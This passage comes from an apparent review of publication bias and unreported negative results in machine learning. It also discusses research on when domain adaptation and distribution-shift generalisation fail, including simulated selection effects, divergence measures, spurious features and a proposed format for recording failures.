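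Evidence from other fields suggests that many studies are never written up or published. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a study of social science experiments which found that about two-thirds of the null results had never been written up. *Publication and related biases in health services research* describes a survey of people who evaluate health information systems. Only half of the evaluations they reported had appeared in journals or proceedings. Common reasons for not publishing were that the results wouldn't interest others, that nobody had time to write, or that the study was only for internal use. Only 19% of the people contacted replied, and the survey covered all unpublished studies, not just those with negative results.

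A team whose method fails may keep changing it until it works. Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019), in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, call this "grad student descent". Students adjust a model by trial and error, continue in whatever direction improves the score, and invent an explanation once they have a publishable result, which is the "hypothesising after the results are known" (HARK) of the title. The versions that failed never appear in their paper.

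Space is also limited. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, allows nine pages including figures. A table of results for twelve domain pairs fits easily, but explaining why a method lost on four of them may take several more experiments and another page or two. Page limits are a better excuse for not explaining a loss than for not reporting it, because authors can put extra results in an appendix.

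Reviewers may reject a method because it doesn't beat earlier scores. The reviewing guidelines for the main language-processing conferences warn against this and against dismissing a result because it is negative, calling such shortcuts "lazy thinking". *LazyReview: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from real reviews. In one, the reviewer complained that transfer learning had brought no significant improvement and added, "This is not surprising." According to the guidelines, a finding can seem obvious in retrospect even if the field didn't already know it.

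Lazy thinking accounted for 24.3% of the problems that authors reported with their reviews at a major 2023 conference, which didn't break the figure down by type of lazy thinking. In the examples that Purkayastha and colleagues labelled, the most common type was an unjustified demand for more experiments. Dismissing negative results was less common, but that doesn't show that reviewers welcome them, since reviewers can only dismiss the ones that authors submit.

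### How selection turns no effect into a gain

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* describes ten hypothetical teams that test the same promising idea, which doesn't work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The other two publish good results, one obtained by luck and the other by optimising the method's characteristics.

A simple calculation shows how large the distortion from luck alone could be. Suppose a method has no effect on target accuracy, but each group's measured gain over the source-only model varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the variation follows a normal distribution and the groups are independent, the best of ten results is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value:

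$$0 + 1.54 \times 2 \approx +3.1 \text{ points}$$

If only the most successful group publishes, the literature will show a gain of about 3 points from a method that does nothing. The table gives the average best result for different numbers of groups, including for a method that really lowers accuracy by a point:

| Groups testing the method | Best result, true effect 0 | Best result, true effect −1 |
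|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | +1.7 | +0.7 |
| 10 | +3.1 | +2.1 |
| 30 | +4.1 | +3.1 |

If ten groups tested a method with a true effect of −1 point, about seven would see negative transfer, but the published result would typically be a gain of 2 points.

A second paper wouldn't necessarily expose the error. Suppose the true effect is zero and every group with a gain above 2 points publishes. One or two of the ten groups will usually publish, with gains averaging about 3 points. If two do, their papers will seem to confirm each other.

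A spread of 2 points is realistic for a single pair. DANN's accuracy varied by about that much between runs in one of Wang and colleagues' Amazon→DSLR tests, and by much more on the tumour patches. But an average over twelve pairs varies less, and groups that share test images and code will make some of the same errors, so the best of ten would stand out less. If the spread came entirely from random seeds, averaging five runs would cut it to 0.9 points and the best of ten to +1.4. Averaging runs would not remove differences caused by tuning or data preparation.

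The bias in this example arises because readers see only some of the reports, even if each group describes its own result accurately.

### New methods that don't win and old methods that fail

Researchers have complained for years that negative results go unpublished. In a section titled "Chronic Allergy to Negative Results", Gencoglu and colleagues (2019) blame both authors, who hold back failures, and journals, which prefer successes, and say that the two causes are hard to separate. Evidence from other fields suggests that authors hold back more negative results than journals reject, but authors may be anticipating what editors want.

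Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make the fullest case for publishing more negative results in machine learning. They trace the first formal definition of publication bias in research on computational methods to 2015. They call a result negative if the experiments fail to reject the usual null hypothesis of an empirical paper, that the proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing ones on a relevant set of problems.

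Karl and colleagues distinguish two kinds of negative result. In a novel-method negative result, a new method fails to beat the best existing ones. In an existing-method negative result, an established method does worse than expected, either in a replication or in a newly found situation where it fails. They think the second kind has a better reputation and gets published more often. One of their examples is a 1994 paper on why recurrent networks, which process sequences, were hard to train. It led to the LSTM, a network designed to avoid the problem.

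Most of the negative transfer in the re-tests involves established methods. For example, DANN was already standard when Sagawa and colleagues found that it made tumour classifiers worse. Papers on new methods also report losses by established methods, because they use them for comparison. Researchers proposing a new method benefit when a rival falls below the source-only model but not when their own method does, so the published losses probably over-represent rivals and under-represent new methods.

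A negative result in Karl's sense needn't involve negative transfer. If the source-only model scores 65%, the best existing method 74% and a new method 72%, the new method falls short of the best but still improves on the source-only model by 7 points. Conversely, a method can have the best average and still do worse than the source-only model on several domain pairs. Counting papers that report negative results therefore wouldn't measure how often adaptation does harm.

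Karl and colleagues argue that benchmark accuracy is a noisy measure of a paper's worth. They cite an analysis of Kaggle prediction contests, which found that in several contests the winner's lead was smaller than the noise in the evaluation. Rewarding high scores also discourages re-testing, because papers that propose new methods are much more likely to be published than papers that check old ones. When failures stay private, other groups spend time and computing power repeating them.

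The authors don't want negative results to make up most of the literature, and they admit that some of their own papers were rejected by reviewers for uncompetitive scores. Their argument is plausible, but they don't measure how many machine-learning experiments go unpublished or how much effort researchers waste repeating them.

### What researchers have measured

The most detailed measurements come from a different part of machine learning. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations describing fluids and compared its speed with a standard numerical method's. Machine learning was faster in 76 articles and slower in four, and results were similar or varied in the other two.

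Weak baselines explain some of these wins. In 60 of the 76 articles, the comparison was unfair to the standard method, for instance because the method was set to be far more accurate than the neural network, which made it slower. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method outperformed the neural network in seven.

McGreivy and Hakim also took a random sample of articles in the field and found 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones.

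McGreivy and Hakim compared two groups of articles to see whether authors hide unfavourable results. Of the 76 articles in which machine learning won, 61 (80%) mention its speed or cost advantage in the abstract. The other group was a random sample of 60 articles about a type of neural network that, they say, its users know is slower than standard methods. Only five of these (8%) mention the comparison in the abstract, and seven (12%) mention it anywhere.

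The gap between 80% and 8% exaggerates the bias, because articles had to compare speed or the amount of computation somewhere to enter the first group but not the second. Among articles that made the comparison, similar proportions put it in the abstract: 61 of 76 in the first group and five of seven in the second. Still, only 12% of articles in the second group mentioned a disadvantage that their authors probably knew about. McGreivy and Hakim say that they have evidence of reporting bias, not proof.

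Measuring publication bias directly would require a list of the experiments people started, including the ones they abandoned. Medicine has registries of clinical trials for this purpose, but domain adaptation has nothing comparable. Another option is an anonymous survey. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, describe one in which 67% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to selective reporting, and suggest that it would be easy to run the same survey in machine learning.

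Recent papers mostly take their figures from other studies. Lee cites McGreivy and Hakim for machine learning and otherwise relies on figures from other sciences, as does *Dead Science Walking* (2026). *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of ways to save computation by using only part of a system for each input, tests for publication bias directly. It compares the share of reports claiming an improvement in papers from named journals and conferences with the share in preprints, adjusting for scale and year. The same test would work for adaptation papers, with the outcome being whether the adapted model does worse than the source-only model. It could show whether conferences favour successes, but not how many failures were never written up.

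### Three objections

The most common objection is that a failure may only reflect bad tuning or a programming error. This was a serious concern for some losses in the re-tests, such as those of STAR and UCON. Karl and colleagues reply that a gain can also come from lucky settings or hand-picked datasets, so reviewers should examine gains and losses equally closely. That is fair, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether to believe a particular loss.

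Lee proposes sorting failures into three types: flawed experiments, sound experiments that found no effect, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two it was. One way researchers can keep a failure out of the third group is to show that their code works where the method is known to succeed, as Sagawa and colleagues did on DomainNet. A failure elsewhere is then unlikely to be due to a simple bug.

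Researchers can also report every setting they tried. Bell and Kampman recommend this as "multiverse analysis", which means showing the results for all reasonable choices, not just the chosen one. If a method does worse than the source-only model at each of 100 settings, a critic would have to argue that the search covered the wrong range.

Another objection to publishing failures is that they are too easy to produce. Anyone can make adaptation fail by setting the learning rate too high, and Lee warns that a flood of careless failure reports could be worse than the current lack of them. Karl and colleagues agree that predictable failures are usually not worth publishing, and want authors to analyse the cause of unexpected ones. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* lists what a good negative paper should contain: what the researchers expected, what controls they used, when the method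 fails, evidence of the cause, and what the result implies for later work. Plank and colleagues' study of importance weighting, which tests the vocabulary explanation, comes close to this standard.

Surprise is a less useful standard for reporting results on individual source-target pairs. A hospital would want to know that DANN had failed between two particular scanners even if the failure surprised no specialist. And if only surprising failures are published, readers can't tell how common failure is. Routine failures may not deserve their own papers, but researchers could include them in the full results tables of papers they are already writing.

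That would also partly answer the third objection, that reviewers have no time for more papers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 valid submissions to the main track, of which the conference accepted 5,290. According to figures Lee cites, submissions to ICLR, another large conference, rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026. A separate paper for every failed experiment would add to reviewers' workload, but an extra row or column in an existing table would add much less and might save other groups from repeating the experiment.

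Karl and colleagues suggest that conferences encourage authors to describe what didn't work, in an appendix if necessary. They suggest giving no credit for this, because some authors might invent failures to earn it. They see contests as a good place to start, because winners are often invited to write a paper and can be frank when its publication is already certain. The organisers of iWildCam 2022, a contest on wildlife photographs, encouraged participants to share surprising negative results.

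### Workshops and a new conference category

Several workshops and journals have invited negative results, with mixed success. Computer vision researchers held a first workshop on them in 2017. NeurIPS has hosted one called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", whose 2023 edition covered failures of foundation models. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP is still running in 2026 and accepts work on topics such as misleading evaluation metrics and faulty data pipelines. But Karl and colleagues report that an online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning has seen little recent activity, and that nobody followed up a 2011 special issue on unexpected results. They also point out that one workshop a year for all of machine learning gives researchers in a small subfield little chance to publish.

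In 2026, NeurIPS went further and added negative results to its main track. It asks authors to choose one of five contribution types, including "Negative Results" for papers whose main contribution is understanding such a result (NeurIPS, 2026). One of its model examples is a 2016 paper which showed that the usual explanations of why models generalise do not work for deep networks.

NeurIPS has a category for negative results, but its reviewing guidelines require deeper analysis than an observation that an experiment didn't turn out as hoped. The result must matter to the field and contradict a popular belief, although the paper doesn't have to offer a solution. A paper explaining why feature matching fails for a whole class of medical images might qualify, but a table showing that adaptation hurt performance on six pairs of hospitals probably wouldn't. The category is too new for anyone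 to judge its effect.

### Deciding on publication before the results

Pre-registration means publicly stating the hypotheses, experiments and analysis before running the experiments. For an adaptation study, a team might list all twelve Office-Home pairs, the source-only baseline, the number of settings it will try and the validator it will use to choose among them. The team could still publish nothing if the results were poor, but it could not leave out two pairs with bad results without readers noticing.

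A registered report also removes the reason to drop negative results. Reviewers judge the question and methods before the experiments take place, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the outcome. Gencoglu and colleagues proposed this kind of "results-blind" review for machine learning in 2019, but conceded that there were too few good reviewers to handle every paper this way. McGreivy and Hakim also recommend it. Karl and colleagues suggest a quicker version in which reviewers first judge a draft without results and then check the complete paper. This version doesn't guarantee publication, so reviewers could still favour high scores at the second stage.

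The best evidence that registered reports affect the share of positive results comes from psychology. Lee cites a comparison in which 96% of 152 standard papers had positive results, against 44% of 71 registered reports. The format may not account for the whole difference, because researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

Machine learning has made little use of these methods. Several major conferences have held workshops for pre-registered papers, but Karl and colleagues say the practice hasn't caught on, partly because the field moves fast and researchers want to be able to change their plans. Tuning is also hard to pre-register, according to Bell and Kampman, because it is exploratory and nobody can predict the best settings in advance. They suggest registering the tuning procedure instead, or clearly separating early exploration from the final test.

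### Checklists, badges and replications

Checklists ask authors to state details such as how they chose their settings. Bell and Kampman welcome them but note that the requirements are never binding. A small reward may work better. After one journal they describe began putting a badge on papers with good research practices, the share of papers with public data rose from 3% to 39%. Admitting a failure may hurt authors more than sharing data does, so a badge for complete results might have less effect.

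Replications are better suited to finding failures of established methods. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which invites researchers to repeat published work, began in 2018 as a small community experiment. After eight editions, NeurIPS made it an official track in 2026. But replications of adaptation methods would be more informative if they added new source-target pairs, because repeating only the original pairs will miss losses on others.

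### Searching records of failure

Lee argues that language models have made failures more useful to publish. Finding someone else's failed attempt used to take more effort than repeating it, but a model can now search thousands of records quickly. *Dead Science Walking* is about AI systems that do research and learn from a literature that contains too few failures.

Some support for this comes from chemistry, where researchers improved a language model's predictions of reaction outcomes by including failed reactions in its training data. Lee also proposes asking language models to predict the results of several hundred completed clinical trials, with and without records of related failures, but hasn't run the test. Better search wouldn't give researchers a reason to write the records. Lee expects that researchers will still be under pressure to produce successes unless hiring and promotion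 committees give credit for reporting failures.

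## What the pattern of failures shows about where models generalise

More published failures would help a hospital forecast its own result only if the failures follow a pattern. Researchers have looked for patterns mainly in the performance drop, which is the accuracy a source-only model loses when tested on the target instead of the source. Negative transfer is a further loss caused by adaptation. A model might fall from 95% to 75% and then recover with adaptation, or fall only to 93% and then get worse with it. But the drop does measure how well a model generalises without adaptation, and some causes of large drops also make adaptation fail.

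### Forecasting from the distance between domains

*Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) tested whether accuracy on language tasks falls further when the domains are further apart. It used 12 measures of distance, sorted into three families. Geometric measures turn each domain into a list of numbers and compare the lists, for example by the angle between them (cosine distance). Information-theoretic measures compare probability distributions, such as how often each word occurs. Higher-order measures compare finer properties of the features that a network computes. They include MMD, CORAL and the proxy A-distance, the estimate from Ben-David's theory that depends on how well a classifier can tell the domains apart.

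The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on one domain and tested it on others without adaptation, in 130 scenarios. The table gives the correlation between distance and performance drop for seven of the measures, where 1 would be a perfect forecast.

| Measure | Family | Part-of-speech tagging | Finding names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Geometric | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
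| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | Information-theoretic | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Jensen–Shannon | Information-theoretic | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Rényi | Information-theoretic | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Proxy A-distance | Higher-order | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| MMD (one version) | Higher-order | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| CORAL | Higher-order | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

The best measure accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in performance drops for tagging and for finding names, and about half for sentiment, judging by the squared correlations. Cosine distance, a popular measure, was almost useless on two of the three tasks. Simple word counts did about as well as features from a modern network. For tagging, Kashyap and colleagues connect this with Plank's finding that unfamiliar words were the main problem.

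All of these measures use only the inputs, so Kashyap and colleagues had to assume covariate shift. If two hospitals had identical images but labelled them differently, every measure in the table would still put them at a distance of zero. The measures also treat each dataset as a single domain. The researchers checked whether texts from the same dataset group together, and found so much overlap that they advise against equating datasets with domains.

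Other scores use the trained model or the target labels as well as the inputs. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys these scores and finds that none is best overall. It cites an evaluation across hundreds of thousands of transfer scenarios in which the results depended on the source models, the datasets, the target tasks and the evaluation protocol. A score may therefore predict transfer well on one benchmark but not on another.

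### Pairs that work in only one direction

In the re-test by Musgrave and colleagues, most methods did worse than the source-only model on W→A, but almost none did on A→W. Most measures of distance between domains can't explain this difference because they are symmetric and give both directions the same value.

KL divergence is not symmetric. If $S(w)$ and $T(w)$ are the frequencies of word $w$ in the source and target, then

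$$\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,T) = \sum_w S(w)\log\frac{S(w)}{T(w)}$$

KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. Suppose a language has only two words, which the source uses equally often, while the target uses one of them 90% of the time. KL is then 0.51 from source to target and 0.37 from target to source. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each domain with the average of the two, is 0.10 in both directions. In Kashyap's tests, however, KL was no better than Jensen–Shannon at predicting performance drops for tagging and sentiment, and it was worse for finding names.

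One reason for uneven drops is that some domains are harder than others, whatever the training data. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) separates this effect from the effect of training elsewhere. Let $SS$ be the source-trained model's score on the source, $ST$ its score on the target, and $TT$ the score of a target-trained model on the target. Then

$$SS - ST = (SS - TT) + (TT - ST)$$

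Suppose models trained and tested at the same hospital score 95% at hospital A and 85% at hospital B, while a model trained at A scores 80% at B and one trained at B scores 90% at A. From A to B, accuracy drops by 15 points, 10 because B is harder and 5 because the model was trained elsewhere. From B to A, accuracy rises by 5 points, because A is 10 points easier but training elsewhere still lowers accuracy by 5. Someone who looked only at the drops would think that the model generalises badly from A to B and very well from B to A. In the paper's experiments, distance between domains was better at predicting the loss from training elsewhere ($TT - ST$), while the difference in difficulty strongly predicted the whole drop.

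The source-only model's scores in the two directions between Webcam and Amazon were only about four points apart. The big difference appeared once the researchers adapted the model, so even a perfect forecast of the drop would have given little warning of it.

### Changed inputs and changed labelling

A drop of ten points calls for different remedies depending on whether the target has unfamiliar inputs or different labels for familiar ones. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) present a way to split the drop into these parts. It compares the two domains on the inputs they have in common. If $p(x)$ is how common an input is in the source and $q(x)$ how common it is in the target, the comparison uses a shared mix in which its frequency is proportional to

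$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

An input that is rare in either domain therefore counts for little.

The staining example from the first section shows how the split works. The source has 90% pale patches and 10% dark ones, and the target has 20% pale and 80% dark. At the source, the classifier is wrong on 2% of pale patches and 30% of dark ones. Suppose the target hospital also labels some borderline patches differently, which raises both error rates there by five points. The formula gives a shared mix of about 65% pale and 35% dark.

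| Mix of patches | Labels | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 4.8% |
| Shared | Source | 11.9% |
| Shared | Target | 16.9% |
| Target | Target | 29.4% |

Each step down the table changes either the inputs or the labels. Moving to the shared mix adds 7.1 points of error, changing the labels adds 5.0, and moving on to the target's mix adds 12.5. The two input changes together account for 19.6 of the 24.6 points added.

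Real images don't come in two types, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict each example's domain and use its probabilities to weight the examples towards the shared mix. The method also needs labelled target examples, though fewer than training a new model would. It fails if the domains have no inputs in common, and it doesn't directly apply to scores such as F1 or accuracy on the worst-off group.

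Cai and colleagues tried it on census data, to predict whether a person has a job, and on satellite images, to identify land use. The table gives the points lost to each part. "Harder mix" means the target has more of the familiar inputs the model already found difficult.

| Shift | Harder mix | Changed labelling | Inputs rare in the source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, West Virginia→Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
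| Jobs, people up to 25→everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| Jobs, too many people up to 25→everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Satellite images, plain training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 7.0 |

The researchers built the three job shifts themselves, so they knew the right answers. For the shift from West Virginia to Maryland, they left education out of the data. People in Maryland have more education on average, so people with the same recorded details had different chances of a job in each state. "Changed labelling" therefore includes missing information as well as different labelling rules. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

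The other two job shifts needed different remedies. Where the source had nobody over 25, training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. Where it had too few older people, giving them more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data. The size of the total drop in accuracy doesn't indicate which remedy to use. The shift from West Virginia to Maryland lowered accuracy by 8.4 points and needed another column of data, while the sample with too many young people had a similar drop of 7.5 points and needed only new weights.

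In the satellite results, DANN cut the loss from changed inputs from 7.4 points to 1.7, as its designers intended. But the loss from changed labelling rose from nothing to 5.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4, and DANN did no better on the target than plain training. Both methods used the same images and labels. Cai and colleagues split the loss using each network's features, and DANN had given images with different labels similar features. The theory of feature matching predicts this kind of damage. The kind of shift therefore depends on the features a model uses to represent the two domains, and isn't a fixed property of the domains.

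### How common changed labelling is

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this split in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, a larger study of tabular data, mostly from the US census and traffic records. Accuracy fell by more than eight points on 169 of the source-target pairs they studied. Changed labelling was the main cause for most of these, although the paper gives the share as 80% in one place and 87.2% in another. A revised version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* by Wang, Liu and colleagues, expands the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, and changed labelling is still the most common kind of shift.

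Feature matching and reweighting mostly correct for changes in the inputs, so these results suggest that they would often be unsuited to such data. Neither study tests this directly, but the revised version reports that methods designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones, and that choices such as model type and settings mattered more.

The share is probably much lower for images. Liu and colleagues point out that a photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, whereas a census record leaves out a lot. An income model trained in California will misjudge people in Puerto Rico with similar records because the job market there is different. For pathology, the share may fall in between, since the tumour is visible in the patch but hospitals can disagree about borderline cases.

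### When source accuracy predicts target accuracy

A hospital without target labels can still measure source accuracy, so it would help if the model that does best on the source also did best on the target. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this often holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted each one's target accuracy against its source accuracy. They stretched both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, so that the step from 98% to 99% counts about eleven times as much as the step from 50% to 51%. On this scale, the models lay close to a straight line:

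$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy}) + b$$

The fit, $R^2$, is 1 when every model lies exactly on the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy. It was 0.99 or more for several pairs of everyday image collections and 0.98 for satellite images from later years. For animals in camera-trap photos, it was 0.88 for pretrained models but only 0.54 for models trained from scratch. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of data usually moved it along the line. A close fit helps to rank models, but it doesn't mean that they generalise well, because target accuracy was often well below source accuracy.

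The tumour patches in Camelyon17 were a clear exception. Models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs for each model didn't remove the variation. Strongly distorting the training images reduced it, which fits the large gain Sagawa and colleagues got from such distortions on the same data.

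Liu and colleagues made the same comparison on tabular data, with 22 algorithms and 200 settings for each. The table shows seven of their source-target pairs:

| Task and shift | Drop, points | Share from changed labelling | Fit ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger→older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health cover, 2010→2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Taxi trips, New York→Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
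| Public health cover, Nebraska→Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Moving home, Mississippi→Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income, California→Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Road accidents, California→Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |

The two income shifts have similar drops, of 11.2 and 10.3 points, but source accuracy is a good guide for the shift caused by changed inputs and a poor one for the shift caused mostly by changed labelling. This suggests that the kind of shift matters more than its size. The full table is less clear, because the largest drop also has the worst fit and the share from changed labelling doesn't explain the order of the bottom five rows. Seven pairs are too few to separate the two explanations.

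### When better source accuracy means worse target accuracy

Source accuracy is a poor guide to target accuracy when the two are weakly related, and a misleading one when they are inversely related. Teney and colleagues report inverse relations on real data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). Later papers describe these as a minority of cases that appear when researchers compare a more varied set of models.

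The relationship a study finds between source and target accuracy depends on which models it includes. Suppose 95% of tumour slides at the source hospital carry a pen mark, 95% of normal slides don't, and the target hospital doesn't mark its slides. A model that relies entirely on the mark scores 95% at the source and 50% at the target, while one that relies on the cells scores 90% at both. If a study includes both models, higher source accuracy goes with lower target accuracy. If it includes only models that rely on the cells, and these score 85%, 88% and 90% at both hospitals, source and target accuracy are perfectly positively correlated.

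The pen mark is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the source domain but has no stable connection to it. Networks often use such features even when they don't need to. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* that this can happen even when another feature, such as an animal's shape, identifies the class perfectly.

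Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that spurious features reversed the trend when they occurred together with wrong labels. In one experiment, a network had to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or not. Each digit's colour was linked to its label, but less strongly in the target data. The researchers also mislabelled some of the training digits and trained the network until it fitted every training label. Networks that were better on the source were also better on the target when few labels were wrong, but worse when many were.

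The same reversal appeared in more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, where the researchers had linked land use to region and added label noise at a rate of 0.5. It disappeared when the labels were clean or when the networks did not fit every wrong label, so the spurious link between land use and region was not enough to cause it on its own.

A network can fit a wrong label only by using some detail that has nothing to do with the class. Sanyal and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that such details can be very costly when they change. Suppose the model uses $k$ irrelevant features, and the shift changes those features but not the relevant ones. Under certain conditions, the chance that the shift makes the model misclassify an input it had assigned to the positive class is at least $1-e^{-\Gamma}$, where

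$$\Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

Here $\tau$ and $M$ are bounds on the smallest and largest weights the model gives the irrelevant features, $\gamma$ is how strongly the shift pushes those features against the model, $\sigma$ is the shift's random spread, and $C$ is the model's largest score for any such input. With $\tau = M = \sigma = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $C = 2$, the chance of an error is at least 36% with ten irrelevant features and at least 98% with forty.

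More data doesn't necessarily help, because a larger dataset with the same rate of mislabelling contains more wrong labels to fit. In the paper's simulations, more data always raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy when some labels were wrong. The researchers deliberately added large amounts of noise and spurious links, so the experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary datasets. They are still another reason for concern about training on wrong pseudo-labels.

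### Groups hidden inside a test set

A positive trend over a whole test set can hide an inverse one for part of it. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which 90% of the examples came from a majority group and 10% from a minority. In the target, the two groups were equally common. Source and target accuracy are then

$$\text{source} = 0.9\,m + 0.1\,n, \qquad \text{target} = 0.5\,m + 0.5\,n$$

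where $m$ and $n$ are the accuracies on the majority and the minority. If a change to the model raises $m$ from 90% to 94% and lowers $n$ from 60% to 50%, source accuracy rises from 87% to 89.6% and target accuracy falls from 75% to 72%. Liang and colleagues found ranges of accuracy in which gains for the majority consistently went with losses for the minority. Across all models, the relation between the two groups was a curve, and stronger spurious features made it more curved.

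Researchers may not know which groups to check. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search for them automatically in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They train hundreds or thousands of models and record which target examples each one gets right. They then use a program to look for a set of these examples, of a chosen size, on which the models with the best source accuracy tend to do worst.

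For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four collections and tested them on a fifth. Over the whole target, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the target, the correlation was −0.60. The table gives the largest subset they found for each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| Target | Share of the target |
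|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 75% |
| Toxic comments | 50% |
| Tumour patches, hospital 5 | 40% |
| VLCS photographs | 30% |
| Tumour patches, hospital 4 | 25% |
| Camera-trap photographs | 25% |
| PACS sketches | 6% |

With so many possible subsets, a search might find an inverse trend by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by selecting the examples with one set of models and measuring the correlation on a different set of models. Randomly chosen subsets had strong positive correlations, and the examples that models most often got wrong had weak ones, so the method isn't just picking out hard or mislabelled images.

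It is less clear what the selected examples have in common. In the camera-trap photographs, they included partly hidden animals and infrared shots. In the X-rays, 68% of the subset had a condition in the category "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of the whole target, a difference too small to explain the reversal. The correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy the better models lose. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes some of the best models at one hospital as the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. This means they ranked low on those patients as a group, and the gap in accuracy could be small.

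Salaudeen and colleagues describe the positive trend as "often an artifact" of pooling in one version of the abstract, but write that it "can be" one in the conference proceedings version. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better because the subset was very small for PACS. A related paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argues that the positive trends come from the choice of target data. On this view, popular benchmarks leave out the shifts in which a spurious feature stops working, so the trend appears partly because nobody tested those pairs.

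Label-free estimates of accuracy don't solve the problem, since *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that they fail on groups defined by strong spurious features.

### What a record of failures should contain

The studies above and the re-tests in earlier sections suggest that a useful record would start with a list of the available domains and source-target pairs drawn from them at random, before any experiments are run. Twenty hospitals make 380 ordered pairs. With five methods and 20 settings each, testing every pair would take 38,000 training runs, while a random sample of 60 pairs would take 6,000. If adaptation hurt performance on 22% of the sampled pairs, the rate over all 380 would probably be between about 12% and 33%, though the range could be somewhat wider because many pairs share a hospital. Testing some pairs in both directions would show how often the result depends on which hospital is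 the source.

Publishing the list in advance would also separate three kinds of omission. Pairs outside the sample are untested. If a pair in the sample has no result, somebody dropped it, and the record should give the reason. For a pair with a loss, the record should state whether anyone has explained the loss and whether they tested the explanation.

An entry might look like this, with invented numbers:

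| Item | Hospital 4→hospital 2 |
|---|---|
| Source-only model, on the source | 95% |
| Source-only model, on the target | 81% |
| Target-only model, on the target | 93% |
| DANN, settings chosen without target labels | 77% (ten seeds, 72% to 82%) |
| DANN, oracle validation | 83% (ten seeds, 80% to 85%) |
| Rare tumour type, source-only and DANN without labels | 60% and 41% |
| Source-only drop from inputs and from labelling | 11 and 3 points |
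| Explanation of the loss | None tested |

The target-only model here trains on labelled target data that the adaptation methods never see. It scores 93%, so hospital 2 is only two points harder than hospital 4, and training elsewhere accounts for the other 12 points of the drop. DANN loses four points with realistic tuning but gains two with oracle validation. The method can therefore work on this pair, and much of the loss comes from the rule for choosing settings. A reader who saw only one of the DANN scores would have concluded either that DANN fails here or that it works. The source-only model needs as many seeds and as careful a search for settings as DANN.

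The record should include two measurements of the shift, one using the features of a fixed pretrained network and one using those of the adapted model. The first makes it possible to compare different pairs of domains. The second would show whether other methods turn a difference in inputs into a difference in labelling, as DANN did on the satellite images.

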